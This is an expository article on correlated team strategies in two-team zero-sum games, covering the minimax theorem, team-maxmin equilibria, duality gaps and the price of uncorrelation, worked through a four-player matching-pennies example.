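# Ex ante coordination in two-team zero-sum games: correlated team strategies and their linear program

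## Zero-sum games, game trees and two opposing teams

Ex ante coordination is the planning that teammates do before a game in which they cannot talk once play starts. Game theorists study it mainly in contests between two sides with exactly opposed interests. Teammates may agree beforehand on tactics and on random numbers to share, but each then acts alone on what he or she sees. The standard examples are bridge, and poker in which two players secretly collude against a third. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2020), in *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies*, place such contests midway between two-player zero-sum games, whose theory is well understood, and multiplayer games in general.

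Most work on the subject concerns how much a team can guarantee itself without talking, and how to compute the plan that achieves it. The tools for both come from the theory of games between two individual players.

### Two players and a payoff matrix

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other side's loss. Matching pennies is about the smallest example. Two players simultaneously show a penny each, heads (H) or tails (T). The second player pays the first 1 if the pennies match and nothing if they differ.

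| | H | T |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | 1 | 0 |
| **T** | 0 | 1 |

A table like this is a payoff matrix. Each row is a pure strategy of the first player (the row player), each column is a pure strategy of the second (the column player), and each entry is the amount the row player receives when that pair of strategies is played. A pure strategy is a plan that involves no randomization. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies. The player fixes the probabilities, then draws one plan at random according to them. In the standard model, as described in *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality* (von Stengel, 2022), the opponent may know the probabilities but not the result of the draw.

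Randomizing matters most to a player who has to commit first. In *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, Roughgarden (2018) asks whether it is better to go first or second in a zero-sum game. With pure strategies, going first in matching pennies is a disadvantage. A row player who must announce H or T gets 0, since the column player will show the other side. If the column player has to announce first, the row player copies the announcement and gets 1.

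Now let the row player announce a mixed strategy, H with probability $p$ and T with probability $1-p$. The column player can hold the row player's expected payoff to $p$ by showing H, or to $1-p$ by showing T. Mixing H and T gives an average of these two numbers, which is never below the smaller one. The row player is therefore guaranteed the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$, which is largest, at 1/2, when $p=1/2$. The same calculation for a column player who commits first also gives 1/2, so going first is no longer a disadvantage.

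For a general payoff matrix $U$, write $x$ for the row player's mixed strategy and $y$ for the column player's. The expected payoff to the row player is

$$x^\top U y=\sum_i\sum_j x_i\,U_{ij}\,y_j .$$

The maxmin value is the most that the row player can guarantee when committing first. The minmax value is the lowest expected payoff to which the column player can hold the row player when the column player commits first. The maxmin value can never exceed the minmax value, and in 1928 John von Neumann proved that for every payoff matrix they are equal:

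$$\max_x\min_y\; x^\top U y \;=\; \min_y\max_x\; x^\top U y \;=\; v .$$

This is the minimax theorem, and $v$ is the value of the game. A strategy $x$ that attains the maximum and a strategy $y$ that attains the minimum together form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The theorem depends on each side being able to choose any probability distribution over its pure strategies. A single player can always do this, but two teammates who randomize independently cannot produce every distribution over their joint pure strategies.

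Equilibrium strategies can be found by solving a linear program. A linear program asks for numbers that make one weighted sum as large (or as small) as possible while keeping other weighted sums within given limits. For the row player, the numbers are the probabilities in $x$ and the guaranteed payoff $u$. The goal is to make $u$ as large as possible while keeping the expected payoff against every column at least $u$. In matching pennies the limits are $p\ge u$ and $1-p\ge u$, and the solution is $p=u=1/2$. Computers can solve linear programs in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the program, which is why *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) classes two-player zero-sum games as tractable. The section on the equilibrium between two correlated teams derives the linear program for teams.

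The link between games and linear programs is almost as old as linear programming. In October 1947 George Dantzig, who was then developing the method, explained his ideas to von Neumann, who responded with a lecture on duality. Duality pairs each maximization program with a minimization program, and the two have the same optimal value whenever both have solutions that satisfy their constraints. Von Neumann conjectured that this fact was equivalent to his minimax theorem, and mathematicians have commonly assumed so since. Von Stengel shows that the claim needs care. Duality easily proves the minimax theorem, which is the only direction needed to solve games. Dantzig's 1951 proof of the converse relied on an extra assumption, a gap that Ilan Adler closed in 2013.

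### Game trees and hidden cards

Few real games consist of a single simultaneous choice. Players take turns, and some of what happens stays hidden. Theorists describe such a game with a game tree, which starts at the opening position and branches at every move, with one branch for each available action, until it reaches the final positions, where the players receive their payoffs. At a chance move, such as a shuffle or a roll of dice, the outcome follows fixed, known probabilities instead of a player's choice.

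*Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) illustrates these ideas with Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker whose deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in an ante of 1 and receives one card, face down. Player 1 then either checks (bets nothing) or bets 1.

- After a bet, Player 2 either folds, losing the ante, or calls, matching the bet.
- After a check, Player 2 may also check, which ends the betting, or may bet 1. If Player 2 bets, Player 1 must fold or call.

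If nobody folds, the player with the higher card wins 1 from the other player if there was no bet, and 2 if a bet was called.

The deal is the chance move. It has six possible results, each with probability 1/6, since Player 1 can receive any of the three cards and Player 2 either of the remaining two. If Player 1 holds the queen, Player 2 may hold the king or the jack. These are two different positions in the tree, but they form one information set, which is a group of positions that the player to move cannot tell apart. A player must therefore behave the same way at every position in an information set. In all, Kuhn poker has 24 positions at which a player must act, and they fall into 12 information sets of two positions each, six sets for each player.

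A player with perfect recall never forgets what he or she has seen or done. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. On the way to any two positions in the same information set, the player must have passed through the same earlier information sets of his or her own and taken the same actions there. Player 1 meets this condition in the earlier example, when holding the queen and facing a bet after checking. The information set contains two positions, one for each card that Player 2 might hold, but Player 1's own history is the same in both: a queen, then a check. If Player 1 instead forgot the card after checking, all six deals would merge into one information set, even though Player 1 knew the card at the first move, and perfect recall would fail. The same kind of forgetting appears when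 a whole team is treated as a single player, as the section on game trees explains.

Every finite game tree with two players also has a payoff matrix. In a tree, a pure strategy names one action for each of the player's information sets, including those that the player may never reach. Each player in Kuhn poker has six information sets with two actions at each, which makes $2^6=64$ pure strategies, and each entry in the 64-by-64 matrix is the average payoff over the six deals. The minimax theorem therefore applies to Kuhn poker just as it does to matching pennies. Some of the 64 rows are duplicates because, for instance, a Player 1 who bets at once with the queen never has to decide whether to call with it. Player 1 has only 27 distinct strategies. Even without duplicates, the number of pure strategies generally grows exponentially with the number of information sets, and nobody could write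 out the matrix for a full-sized card game.

### Teams

*The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Schulman and Vazirani, 2017) defines a team as a set of players who receive identical payoffs in every outcome. A two-team zero-sum game has two such teams, and whatever one team gains the other loses. Anagnostides and colleagues express this with a single function $u$ of all players' actions. Each of the $n$ players on one team receives $u$, and each of the $m$ players on the other receives $-u$.

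For game trees, Carminati and colleagues also require every individual player to have perfect recall. They make the teams' total payoffs opposite, rather than the payoffs of individual players. The two conventions differ only when the teams have unequal numbers of players, and then only in the scale of each player's payoff, which doesn't affect anyone's incentives. With one player on each team, both conventions give the ordinary two-player game.

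Bridge fits the definition closely. Two pairs play against each other, partners share a score, and during the bidding each player sees only their own hand. After the bidding, one player, the declarer, also plays their partner's cards, so the game becomes one player against two defenders, who may not communicate privately.

The rules of poker don't include teams, but colluding players form one by agreeing to pool their winnings, since only then do they share a payoff in every outcome. Farina, Celli and colleagues (2018), in *Ex ante coordination and collusion in zero-sum multi-player extensive-form games*, give examples outside recreation, including bidders who collude in an auction, where talking during the sale is illegal, and allies in a war who have neither the time nor the means to talk during battle. Schulman and Vazirani use less literal examples of teams: a firm, whose members share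 an interest but coordinate poorly, and a biological species, in which the genes are the players and each gene's variants are its actions.

These games differ from the two-player case because teammates cannot talk privately during play. *Correlated strategies and team coordination* (Farina, 2021) points out that if they could communicate freely and privately, the team would in effect be one player, and the existing two-player methods would apply directly. In bridge, the defenders can share information about their hands only through the cards they play, which the declarer also sees. The defenders therefore act on different information, and any further coordination has to come from what they agreed beforehand.

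### The running example: two-against-two pennies

In a small extension of matching pennies, teammates still face the difficulty of acting separately, but there are no hidden cards. Teams A and B have two players each. All four players show a penny at the same time, either heads (H) or tails (T), so nobody sees another player's choice before making their own.

- If B's two pennies differ, team A receives 1.
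- If B's two pennies match, team A receives 1 only when both of A's pennies show that same side. Otherwise it receives 0.

Team B loses whatever team A receives. In the table, each row is a pair of choices by the two members of A, each column is a pair of choices by the two members of B, and each entry is the payoff to A.

| A's pennies \ B's pennies | HH | HT | TH | TT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HH** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
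| **HT** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **TH** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **TT** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The game is a variant of an example by Schulman and Vazirani. Their payoffs are −1 and 1 rather than 0 and 1, and they score a tie when neither team's pennies match, whereas here team A wins. The second difference affects only the four cells in the middle of the table, and their analysis works for any payoff there from a loss to a win.

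One can also draw the game as a tree in which the four players move one after another without seeing any earlier penny. The tree has no chance moves, and each player has exactly one information set. The last player's set contains eight positions, one for each way the first three pennies could lie.

Showing different sides never helps a team. Rows HT and TH never give A more than row HH or row TT, and columns HT and TH give A the full payoff of 1 whatever A does. Partners on both teams therefore want to show the same side. But if A's players always showed heads, B's players could always show tails and leave A with nothing, and B would have the same problem if its players always showed one side. Partners need to match each other while keeping the other team guessing between heads and tails, and each has to choose a side without seeing their partner's choice.

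## What a correlated team strategy is

Team A can solve its problem in two-against-two pennies with a single coin. Before the game, its two members toss the coin where B cannot see it. During the game, both show the side it landed on. Their pennies always match, and B still has to guess which side they will show. The rule that A's members follow is a correlated team strategy.

### Distributions over joint plans

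A joint plan is one pure strategy for each member of a team, taken together. Team A has four joint plans in the pennies game: HH, HT, TH and TT. In a game tree a joint plan is usually much longer, since it names an action at every information set of every member. If $\Pi_1,\dots,\Pi_n$ are the members' sets of pure strategies, the set of joint plans is the product $\Pi=\Pi_1\times\dots\times\Pi_n$. A correlated team strategy is a probability distribution $\mu$ over that set:

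$$\mu(\pi)\ge 0\ \text{ for every joint plan } \pi,\qquad \sum_{\pi\in\Pi}\mu(\pi)=1 .$$

Zhang and Sandholm, in *Team Correlated Equilibria in Zero-Sum Extensive-Form Games via Tree Decompositions*, use this definition for both sides of a two-team game.

The team may choose any distribution over its plans. A's coin gives probability 1/2 to HH, 1/2 to TT and 0 to the other two plans. Players who randomize independently cannot produce this distribution. Suppose the first member shows heads with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$. The plan HT then has probability $p(1-q)$, which is zero only if $p=0$ or $q=1$. But $p=0$ rules out HH, and $q=1$ rules out TT.

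The plans themselves are deterministic. *Faster Algorithms for Optimal Ex-Ante Coordinated Collusive Strategies* notes that this does not put the team at a disadvantage. If a plan told the second member to toss a private coin during play, the team could toss that coin in advance and replace the plan with two deterministic ones, each with half the original probability. Every outcome of the game would be exactly as likely as before.

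### Equilibrium between two teams

When A uses the correlated strategy $\mu_A$ and B uses $\mu_B$, A's expected payoff is

$$u(\mu_A,\mu_B)=\sum_{\pi}\sum_{\rho}\mu_A(\pi)\,\mu_B(\rho)\,u(\pi,\rho),$$

where $u(\pi,\rho)$ is A's payoff when A plays the joint plan $\pi$ and B plays $\rho$, averaged over any chance moves. The formula multiplies the two probabilities because the teams draw their plans separately, so A's draw carries no information about B's.

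A team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation, or TMECor, is a pair $(\mu_A,\mu_B)$ from which neither team can profitably move:

$$u(\mu_A',\mu_B)\;\le\;u(\mu_A,\mu_B)\;\le\;u(\mu_A,\mu_B')\qquad\text{for all } \mu_A',\ \mu_B' .$$

In the pennies game, both teams toss a shared coin, and A's expected payoff is 1/2 (derived in the section on the linear program).

Celli and Gatti (2018) defined TMECor for one team facing a single adversary in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, and Carminati and colleagues apply it to two teams. Zhang and Sandholm call it "team correlated equilibrium", while Farina, Celli and colleagues, in *Ex ante coordination in team games*, keep the abbreviation but use "Cor" to mean "coordination".

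A Nash equilibrium among the individual players would be too weak a requirement. As Carminati and colleagues point out, two teammates may both be unable to gain by switching alone and yet gain by switching together. In the pennies game, this happens if A always plays HH and B always plays TT, which gives A 0. Neither member of A can gain alone, because HT and TH also earn 0 against TT, and B's members have no reason to change, because they lose nothing. The four players are therefore in a Nash equilibrium, although A would receive 1 if both its members switched to tails. TMECor rules this out by requiring that neither team could gain from any joint change of strategy.

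### Envelopes and a common clock

Farina describes how a team can play a correlated strategy. The teammates meet in secret and write down the joint plans they may use, putting each in a separate envelope. Just before the game, they pick an envelope at random, using probabilities they have agreed on, and each member plays their part of the plan inside.

Two envelopes are enough for the pennies game. In a card game, each plan would tell every team member what to do with any hand they might hold, after any moves they might see. The envelope is drawn before the cards are dealt, so the choice of envelope cannot depend on the cards. A member's actions can depend on their own cards, but they can depend on a partner's cards only as far as the partner's visible moves reveal them.

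Farina observes that the members can pick the envelope without meeting if they can all see a signal, such as a common clock. A computer's random number generator is a fixed calculation that starts from a number called a seed, so the same seed always gives the same output. At a planning meeting, perhaps weeks before the game, the members can number their envelopes, choose a generator and agree to seed it with the game's starting time. Just before the game, each member runs the generator separately and gets the same envelope.

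The opponents can also read the clock, so they could repeat the calculation if they knew the generator and the numbering of the envelopes. The team therefore has to keep some part of the calculation secret, such as a number that its members add to the time.

### Keeping the draw secret

As with any mixed strategy, the opponents may know the envelopes and their probabilities, but not which envelope the team picked. Zhang and Sandholm assume in their model that a team's shared randomness stays hidden from the other team. *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (2021) likewise describes a random source available to all players on one team but to nobody on the other.

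In the pennies game, if B's players learn that A's coin landed heads, they show two tails, and if it landed tails, they show two heads. A's guarantee then falls from 1/2 to 0. A's members would do better to each toss their own coin, which guarantees 1/4, as the next section shows. If B learns the result with probability $q$, A's expected payoff from the shared coin is $(1-q)/2$, so the shared coin beats separate tosses when $q$ is below 1/2.

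*Dicey Games* (Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini, 2026) shows that a team facing one opponent gains nothing from a random source that the opponent can see. If the opponent sees the roll of the team's die before replying, each possible roll gives the team some expected payoff against the opponent's best reply to that roll. The team can ignore the die and always play as if the roll with the highest expected payoff had come up, and it will do at least as well as it did on average with the die.

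Sometimes a team's moves reveal its draw. If A's first penny lay face up before B moved, B's players could infer the envelope and show the other side. The definition of TMECor already accounts for this, because B's joint plans would then specify a reply to each penny B might see, and A would have to choose its distribution with those replies in mind.

### Agreements, random numbers and messages

A team can agree on strategies without sharing any random numbers. For example, A's members might agree beforehand that each will toss their own coin during play. They have coordinated their probabilities, but neither knows how the other's coin will land, so their strategies are still independent. Some descriptions in the literature blur this difference. Farina describes the team-maxmin equilibrium (TME), the best a team can guarantee with independent strategies, as the case in which teammates cannot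 communicate at all, and so do Celli and Gatti. But by definition the team chooses the best combination of strategies, and teammates would normally need to agree on one. Brice and colleagues state more explicitly that, in their basic game, teammates may talk beforehand to agree on a strategy but do not see each other's random choices.

A team can also share a random source among only some of its members. Brice and colleagues consider a three-player team playing matching pennies against one opponent, where the team wins only if all four players make the same choice. The team wins with probability 1/8 if its members randomize independently, 1/4 if two of them share a random source and 1/2 if all three do.

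Now suppose that each pair of teammates shares a die that the third cannot see, so each player sees two of the three dice. Each die gives a random number between 0 and 1. In the best strategy, a player says heads if both numbers are at least some threshold $\alpha$, and tails otherwise. All three say heads if every die reaches the threshold, which has probability $(1-\alpha)^3$. All three say tails if at least two dice fall below it, which has probability $3\alpha^2-2\alpha^3$. The opponent will choose whichever side the team is less likely to agree on, so the team sets the two probabilities equal. This gives $\alpha\approx 0.347$ and a winning probability of about 0.278, slightly better than when only two members share a source. A correlated team strategy, as defined above, assumes that the whole team shares the same draw.

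A team may also have no ready-made source of shared randomness. *Playing Games with Bounded Entropy* (2017) studies teams whose members can randomize only privately but play the same adversary repeatedly. Gossner and Tomala studied this situation in 2007 as "secret correlation". Any secret the teammates share must come from earlier moves that the adversary observed imperfectly.

Team members can't use agreements or shared random numbers to privately pass on what they learn during the game. Celli and Gatti distinguish coordination before the game from communication during it using two imaginary devices. A correlation device gives each teammate a plan before the game starts, whereas a communication device receives reports during play and sends back recommendations. The communication device can be worth more to the team, for reasons given in the section on why no strategy without communication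 does better.

Teammates can still speak through their moves. Farina and colleagues note that players may agree in advance to use certain actions as signals, for example that they hold particular cards. The opponents see the same actions, so the team may want to put its signals in code. Carminati and colleagues give a small example with two teammates and one opponent:

1. Chance picks 0 or 1 and shows the number to the first teammate only.
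2. The first teammate publicly announces 0 or 1, truthfully or not.
3. The second teammate and the opponent each guess the original number. The team wins only if the teammate is right and the opponent is wrong.

A truthful announcement would help the opponent as much as the partner, so the teammates secretly toss a coin beforehand. The first teammate announces the true number if it lands heads and the other number if it lands tails. The second teammate knows how the coin landed, so they always guess correctly. To the opponent, the announcement is as likely to be false as true, so the team wins half of its games. Without the coin, the opponent can interpret the announcement as well as the partner can, and the team can guarantee winning only a quarter of its games.

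### Why teammates follow the plan

In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced a related idea, correlated equilibrium, for players who each have their own interests. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known distribution $x$ and privately tells each player his or her part. Players are free to ignore the advice, so the distribution is an equilibrium only if each of them wants to obey whenever the others do. For every player $i$, every recommended action $a_i$ and every alternative $a_i'$, this requires

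$$\sum_{a_{-i}} x(a_i,a_{-i})\,\bigl[u_i(a_i,a_{-i})-u_i(a_i',a_{-i})\bigr]\;\ge\;0,$$

where $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else.

The game of chicken shows how much this condition can matter. Youzhi Zhang (2026) uses it in *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* with the following payoffs, where the row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Dare | Chicken out |
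|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Chicken out** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The two players would have the highest total payoff, 12, if both chickened out. A mediator cannot simply recommend that, because each player would rather dare and get 7 instead of 6. Suppose instead that with probability 1/2 the mediator tells both players to chicken out, and with probability 1/4 for each player, it tells that player to dare and the other to chicken out. A player told to chicken out then believes that the other will do the same with probability 2/3. Obeying has an expected payoff of $\tfrac23\cdot 6+\tfrac13\cdot 2=\tfrac{14}{3}$, and daring has the same expected payoff, $\tfrac23\cdot 7=\tfrac{14}{3}$, so the player has no reason to disobey. A player told to dare knows that the other will chicken out, and prefers 7 to 6. The expected total is 10.5. If the mediator told both to chicken out any more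 often, with the remaining probability still split evenly, a player told to chicken out would do better by daring.

Teammates with a shared payoff don't need such incentives, which is why Farina and colleagues prefer the word "coordination" to "correlation". Suppose that in a TMECor $(\mu_A,\mu_B)$, one member of A disobeys a certain instruction whenever it comes up. A then plays some other distribution over joint plans, $\mu_A'$. By the definition of equilibrium, $\mu_A'$ gives A no higher payoff against $\mu_B$ than $\mu_A$ does. The member's payoff is the team's payoff, so the member gains nothing either. *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games* (2020) gives the same reason. In the pennies game, a member of A who shows tails after drawing HH lowers the expected payoff from 1/2 to 0.

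Teammates can also safely see the whole plan. The payoff of $\mu_A$ against $\mu_B$ is an average over the joint plans that A might draw, and no joint plan earns more than this average. Every plan that A draws with positive probability therefore earns exactly the average, so no teammate has a reason to deviate after seeing which plan was drawn. In chicken, by contrast, a player who knew that both had been told to chicken out would dare. Aumann's mediator therefore has to hide each player's advice from the other, and a common clock that showed both players the full plan would not work.

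Schulman and Vazirani connect correlated team strategies to correlated equilibrium by treating the opposing team's best reply as part of the rules. A team's members are then playing a game among themselves with identical payoffs, and their best correlated strategy is the best correlated equilibrium of that game.

### Teammates with different payoffs

When the members' payoffs differ, this argument fails, and the team no longer behaves like one player. Zhang studies such teams. In the main example, the two players in the game of chicken form a team against an adversary who has one clearly better action and always takes it. An analyst who gave both teammates the average of their payoffs would conclude that both should chicken out. With their real payoffs, each would rather dare. The team's total falls from 12 to 9 if one of them dares and to 0 if both do.

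Zhang proposes the co-opetition equilibrium, in which the adversary's strategy is a best response to the team's joint distribution and every teammate wants to obey his or her recommendation, given the adversary's strategy. The best such equilibrium in the example is the mediator's distribution above, with a total of 10.5. In a Nash equilibrium, where the teammates randomize independently, their best total is about 9.3.

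Zhang proves that a co-opetition equilibrium always exists when a team faces a single adversary, because every Nash equilibrium yields one. Finding one is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game that need not be zero-sum, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm. The hardness proof takes any such two-player game, treats one player as the adversary and gives the other a dummy teammate with only one action. The dummy's payoff is set so that the three payoffs sum to zero. The co-opetition equilibria of the new game are then exactly the Nash equilibria of the original.

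A team can count as one player even if its members' payoffs are not identical. Zhang shows that it is enough for each member's gain from any deviation to be a fixed positive multiple of the team's gain. Two poker players who collude and split their winnings 70 to 30 meet this condition, since whatever raises the total raises both shares. The incentive constraints then hold automatically at the team's optimum, and a linear program finds the equilibrium. The same is true if the adversary is also a team that meets the condition. With several teams that do not meet it, an equilibrium of this kind may not exist, because a team's best response can conflict with its members' best responses.

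## What a team loses when its members randomize independently

Teammates who share no random numbers draw their actions separately, so the probability of a joint plan is the product of the members' own probabilities. In two-against-two pennies, this restriction halves what team A can guarantee, and in larger games the loss can be much greater.

### The team-maxmin equilibrium

Von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied a team of this kind playing against a single adversary. Suppose the team has $t$ members with mixed strategies $x_1,\dots,x_t$, the adversary has the mixed strategy $y$, and $u$ is the team's expected payoff. The team-maxmin value is the most that the team can guarantee with independent strategies:

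$$v_{\text{ind}}=\max_{x_1,\dots,x_t}\;\min_y\; u(x_1,\dots,x_t,y).$$

A team-maxmin equilibrium (TME) is a Nash equilibrium in which the team's strategies attain this maximum. Von Stengel and Koller proved that a TME always exists, because for any team strategies that attain the maximum, the adversary has a strategy that forms a Nash equilibrium with them. They also proved that no Nash equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff.

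No Nash equilibrium gives the team more than $v_{\text{ind}}$. In any Nash equilibrium, the adversary's strategy gives the team the lowest payoff that the team's strategies allow, and $v_{\text{ind}}$ is by definition the maximum of this lowest payoff over all the team's independent strategies.

Existence is harder to prove, because the adversary's reply must be one against which no teammate gains by switching. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura 2024) follows the lines of the original proof but replaces linear programming duality with a more general minimax theorem, so the result also covers games with infinitely many strategies.

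1. Take team strategies $\bar x$ that attain $v_{\text{ind}}$, and invent a two-player zero-sum game around them. One player chooses a replacement $x_i$ for every teammate and the other chooses $y$. The payoff adds up what the team would get if each teammate switched alone, $\sum_i u(x_i,\bar x_{-i},y)$, where $\bar x_{-i}$ stands for the unchanged strategies of the others.
2. This sum never multiplies two replacements together, so the ordinary minimax theorem applies to the invented game.
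3. Keeping $\bar x$ guarantees $t\,v_{\text{ind}}$ in the invented game, and nothing guarantees more. Suppose some $\hat x$ did. In the real game, each teammate could then follow $\hat x$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and $\bar x$ otherwise. The cases in which one teammate switches would raise the team's floor by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$. Two or more would switch only with a probability of order $\varepsilon^2$, too rarely to cancel the gain. The team could therefore guarantee more than $v_{\text{ind}}$, which is impossible.
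4. Let $\bar y$ be the adversary's optimal strategy in the invented game. Since $\bar x$ is a best reply to $\bar y$ there, no teammate can gain by switching alone. The adversary cannot gain either, because at $\bar x$ the invented payoff is just $t$ times the real one.

The theorem requires a single adversary. In two-against-two pennies, suppose all four players show heads. Team A receives the full payoff of 1, and neither member of B can reduce it by switching alone, because A also receives 1 when B's pennies don't match. This is a Nash equilibrium, but A cannot guarantee itself anything close to 1.

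### Two-against-two pennies without a shared coin

Let A commit first. Its members show heads with probabilities $p$ and $q$, and B knows both numbers. If B replies with two heads, A receives $pq$ on average. If B replies with two tails, A receives $(1-p)(1-q)$. B will choose whichever is smaller, so A can secure

$$\max_{p,q}\;\min\{\,pq,\;(1-p)(1-q)\,\}=\tfrac14 .$$

The product of the two numbers in the braces is $p(1-p)\cdot q(1-q)$. Neither $p(1-p)$ nor $q(1-q)$ can exceed 1/4, so the product is at most 1/16 and the smaller number is at most 1/4. Team A reaches 1/4 when both members toss fair coins.

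Now let B commit first, with probabilities $r$ and $s$ of heads. If A replies with two heads, it receives 0 only when both of B's pennies show tails, so its expected payoff is $1-(1-r)(1-s)$. If it replies with two tails, its expected payoff is $1-rs$. A picks the larger, so B wants to maximize the smaller of $rs$ and $(1-r)(1-s)$. A faced the same problem when it committed first, and the maximum is again 1/4, so A's expected payoff is 3/4.

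With shared coins, A receives 1/2 whichever team commits first, as the section on the linear program shows. The team that commits first therefore loses 1/4 when its members randomize independently. Schulman and Vazirani call this loss the team's defensive gap. The two teams' defensive gaps add up to the duality gap, the difference that the order of commitment makes, which is 1/2 in this game.

### Why the minimax theorem fails

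A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. The set of all distributions over a team's joint plans is convex, but the set of product distributions is not. For example, "always HH" and "always TT" are both product distributions, but an even mixture of them is the shared coin, which independent players cannot reproduce.

A graph of A's payoffs shows the consequence. Plot A's payoff against two heads on the horizontal axis, $a$, and its payoff against two tails on the vertical axis, $b$. Always showing heads puts A at the point $(1,0)$, and always showing tails puts it at $(0,1)$. With a shared coin of any bias, A can reach every point on the straight line between them, including $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$. With independent strategies, A can reach only the points where

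$$\sqrt a+\sqrt b\le 1 .$$

The edge of this region also runs from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, but it curves towards the origin and crosses the diagonal at $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$. A's guarantee at any point is the smaller of the two coordinates, so the most A can guarantee is $\tfrac14$, at that crossing.

For the minimax theorem to hold, B would need a mixture of replies that keeps A's payoff to at most 1/4 whatever A does. On the graph, such a mixture corresponds to a straight line through $(\tfrac14,\tfrac14)$ with all of A's region on the side nearer the origin, and the line's slope gives B's probabilities. Such a line would exist if the region were convex, but it isn't, and every candidate line has part of the region beyond it. For example, the line $a+b=\tfrac12$, which corresponds to an even mixture, leaves both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ on the far side. Even if B's members could share a coin to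 play this mixture, A could always show heads and receive 1/2.

The theorem can fail when only one side has to coordinate. Farina analyzes a game in which a team of two faces one opponent, each player shows one side of a penny, and the team wins 1 if all three match. The team secures 1/4 when it commits first and 1/2 when the opponent commits first. The duality gap is 1/4 instead of 1/2 because the opponent has no partner to match.

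This game still has a Nash equilibrium worth 1/4 to the team, as von Stengel and Koller's theorem implies, in which all three players toss fair coins. The teammates would get 1/2 if both switched to heads, but neither gains by switching alone. Iimura derives a restricted minimax theorem from this fact. If the team starts from optimal independent strategies and at most one member may depart from them, the order of commitment no longer matters.

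### The largest possible gap between two teams

For two teams of $t$ players with two actions each, Schulman and Vazirani prove that the duality gap can be as large as $2(1-2^{1-t})$ and no larger. They use payoffs between −1 and 1. On a scale from 0 to 1, all differences are half as large, so the formula becomes

$$1-2^{1-t}.$$

It gives 0 for $t=1$, as the minimax theorem implies for two individual players. For $t=2$ it gives 1/2, so no game between two teams of two, with two actions per player, has a larger gap than two-against-two pennies. The maximum is 3/4 with three players per team and above 0.998 with ten.

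The pennies game reaches the maximum for every team size $t$. If the members of the team that commits first each toss a fair coin, they all choose a given side with probability $2^{-t}$, and no other independent strategies make this probability higher for both sides. A therefore receives $2^{-t}$ if it commits first and $1-2^{-t}$ if B does, so when $t$ is large, almost the whole payoff depends on which team commits first.

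If each player has $m$ actions, the gap is at most $1-m^{1-t}$, and some games with large teams come close to this bound. Schulman and Vazirani build these games by choosing a fixed number of joint plans at random and making them the only ones worth playing. In every pair of these plans, one beats the other, and the winners are set so that for any small group of plans, some plan outside the group beats them all. Paul Erdős proved that such arrangements exist. Players who randomize independently can give a noticeable probability to only a few of the chosen plans. The team that replies picks a plan that beats all of those few and wins nearly every time.

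A team is at a disadvantage even if only some of its members commit early. In the pennies game with teams of any size, suppose two members of A commit before anyone on B. The probabilities that both show heads and that both show tails cannot both exceed 1/4, so B's players all choose the side on which those two are less likely to agree. A then receives at most 1/4, however many members it has left to move. Not every game is this sensitive to the order of commitment. Schulman and Vazirani also construct games in which swapping two neighbours in the order changes the outcome only by an amount proportional to $1/t$, yet the duality gap stays above 1/9 as the teams grow.

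The proof of the upper limit also bounds a single team's loss. When payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1, a team that could secure $v$ with a correlated strategy can secure at least $v/m^{t-1}$ with independent ones.

### The price of uncorrelation

Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017), in *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, express the same loss as a ratio for a team facing one adversary. This ratio, the price of uncorrelation, is the value the team can secure with a correlated strategy divided by the value it can secure with independent strategies. For $n$ players ($n-1$ teammates and the adversary) with $m$ actions each, they prove that the ratio is at most $m^{n-2}$ and that some games reach this bound. This agrees with the bound of Schulman and Vazirani, since $t=n-1$.

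A matching game attains the limit. Every player, including the adversary, picks one of $m$ actions, and the team receives 1 if all $n$ picks match and 0 otherwise.

- With shared random numbers, the teammates draw one action uniformly and all play it. The adversary picks the same action with probability $1/m$, so the team's value is $1/m$.
- With independent strategies, they can do no better than each choose uniformly. Whatever the adversary picks, all $n-1$ teammates then pick it with probability $1/m^{n-1}$.

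Dividing $1/m$ by $1/m^{n-1}$ gives $m^{n-2}$. The three-player team from *Dicey Games* is the case $n=4$, $m=2$. Four teammates with ten actions each would win one game in ten with a shared draw and one in 10,000 without one.

To prove that no game has a higher ratio, Basilico and colleagues give a simple algorithm that turns any correlated strategy into independent ones:

1. Compute the team's best correlated strategy by linear programming.
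2. Let one teammate play each action as often as it comes up for that teammate in the correlated strategy.
3. Let every other teammate choose uniformly among the actions that the correlated strategy ever gives them.

If the correlated strategy uses a joint plan with probability $\mu$, the teammate from step 2 plays their part of it with probability at least $\mu$, and each of the other $n-2$ teammates plays theirs with probability at least $1/m$. They randomize independently, so the team plays the whole plan with probability at least $\mu/m^{n-2}$. If no payoff is negative, the team keeps at least $1/m^{n-2}$ of its original value against every action of the adversary.

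Schulman and Vazirani point out that having every teammate copy their own frequencies from the correlated strategy, which may seem more natural, gives no useful bound. Suppose a team of two plays HH with probability 0.99 and TT with probability 0.01. If both members copy these frequencies, TT comes up with probability 0.0001, a hundredth of what the team intended. If one copies and the other tosses a fair coin, HH comes up with probability 0.495 and TT with probability 0.005, each half of what the team intended.

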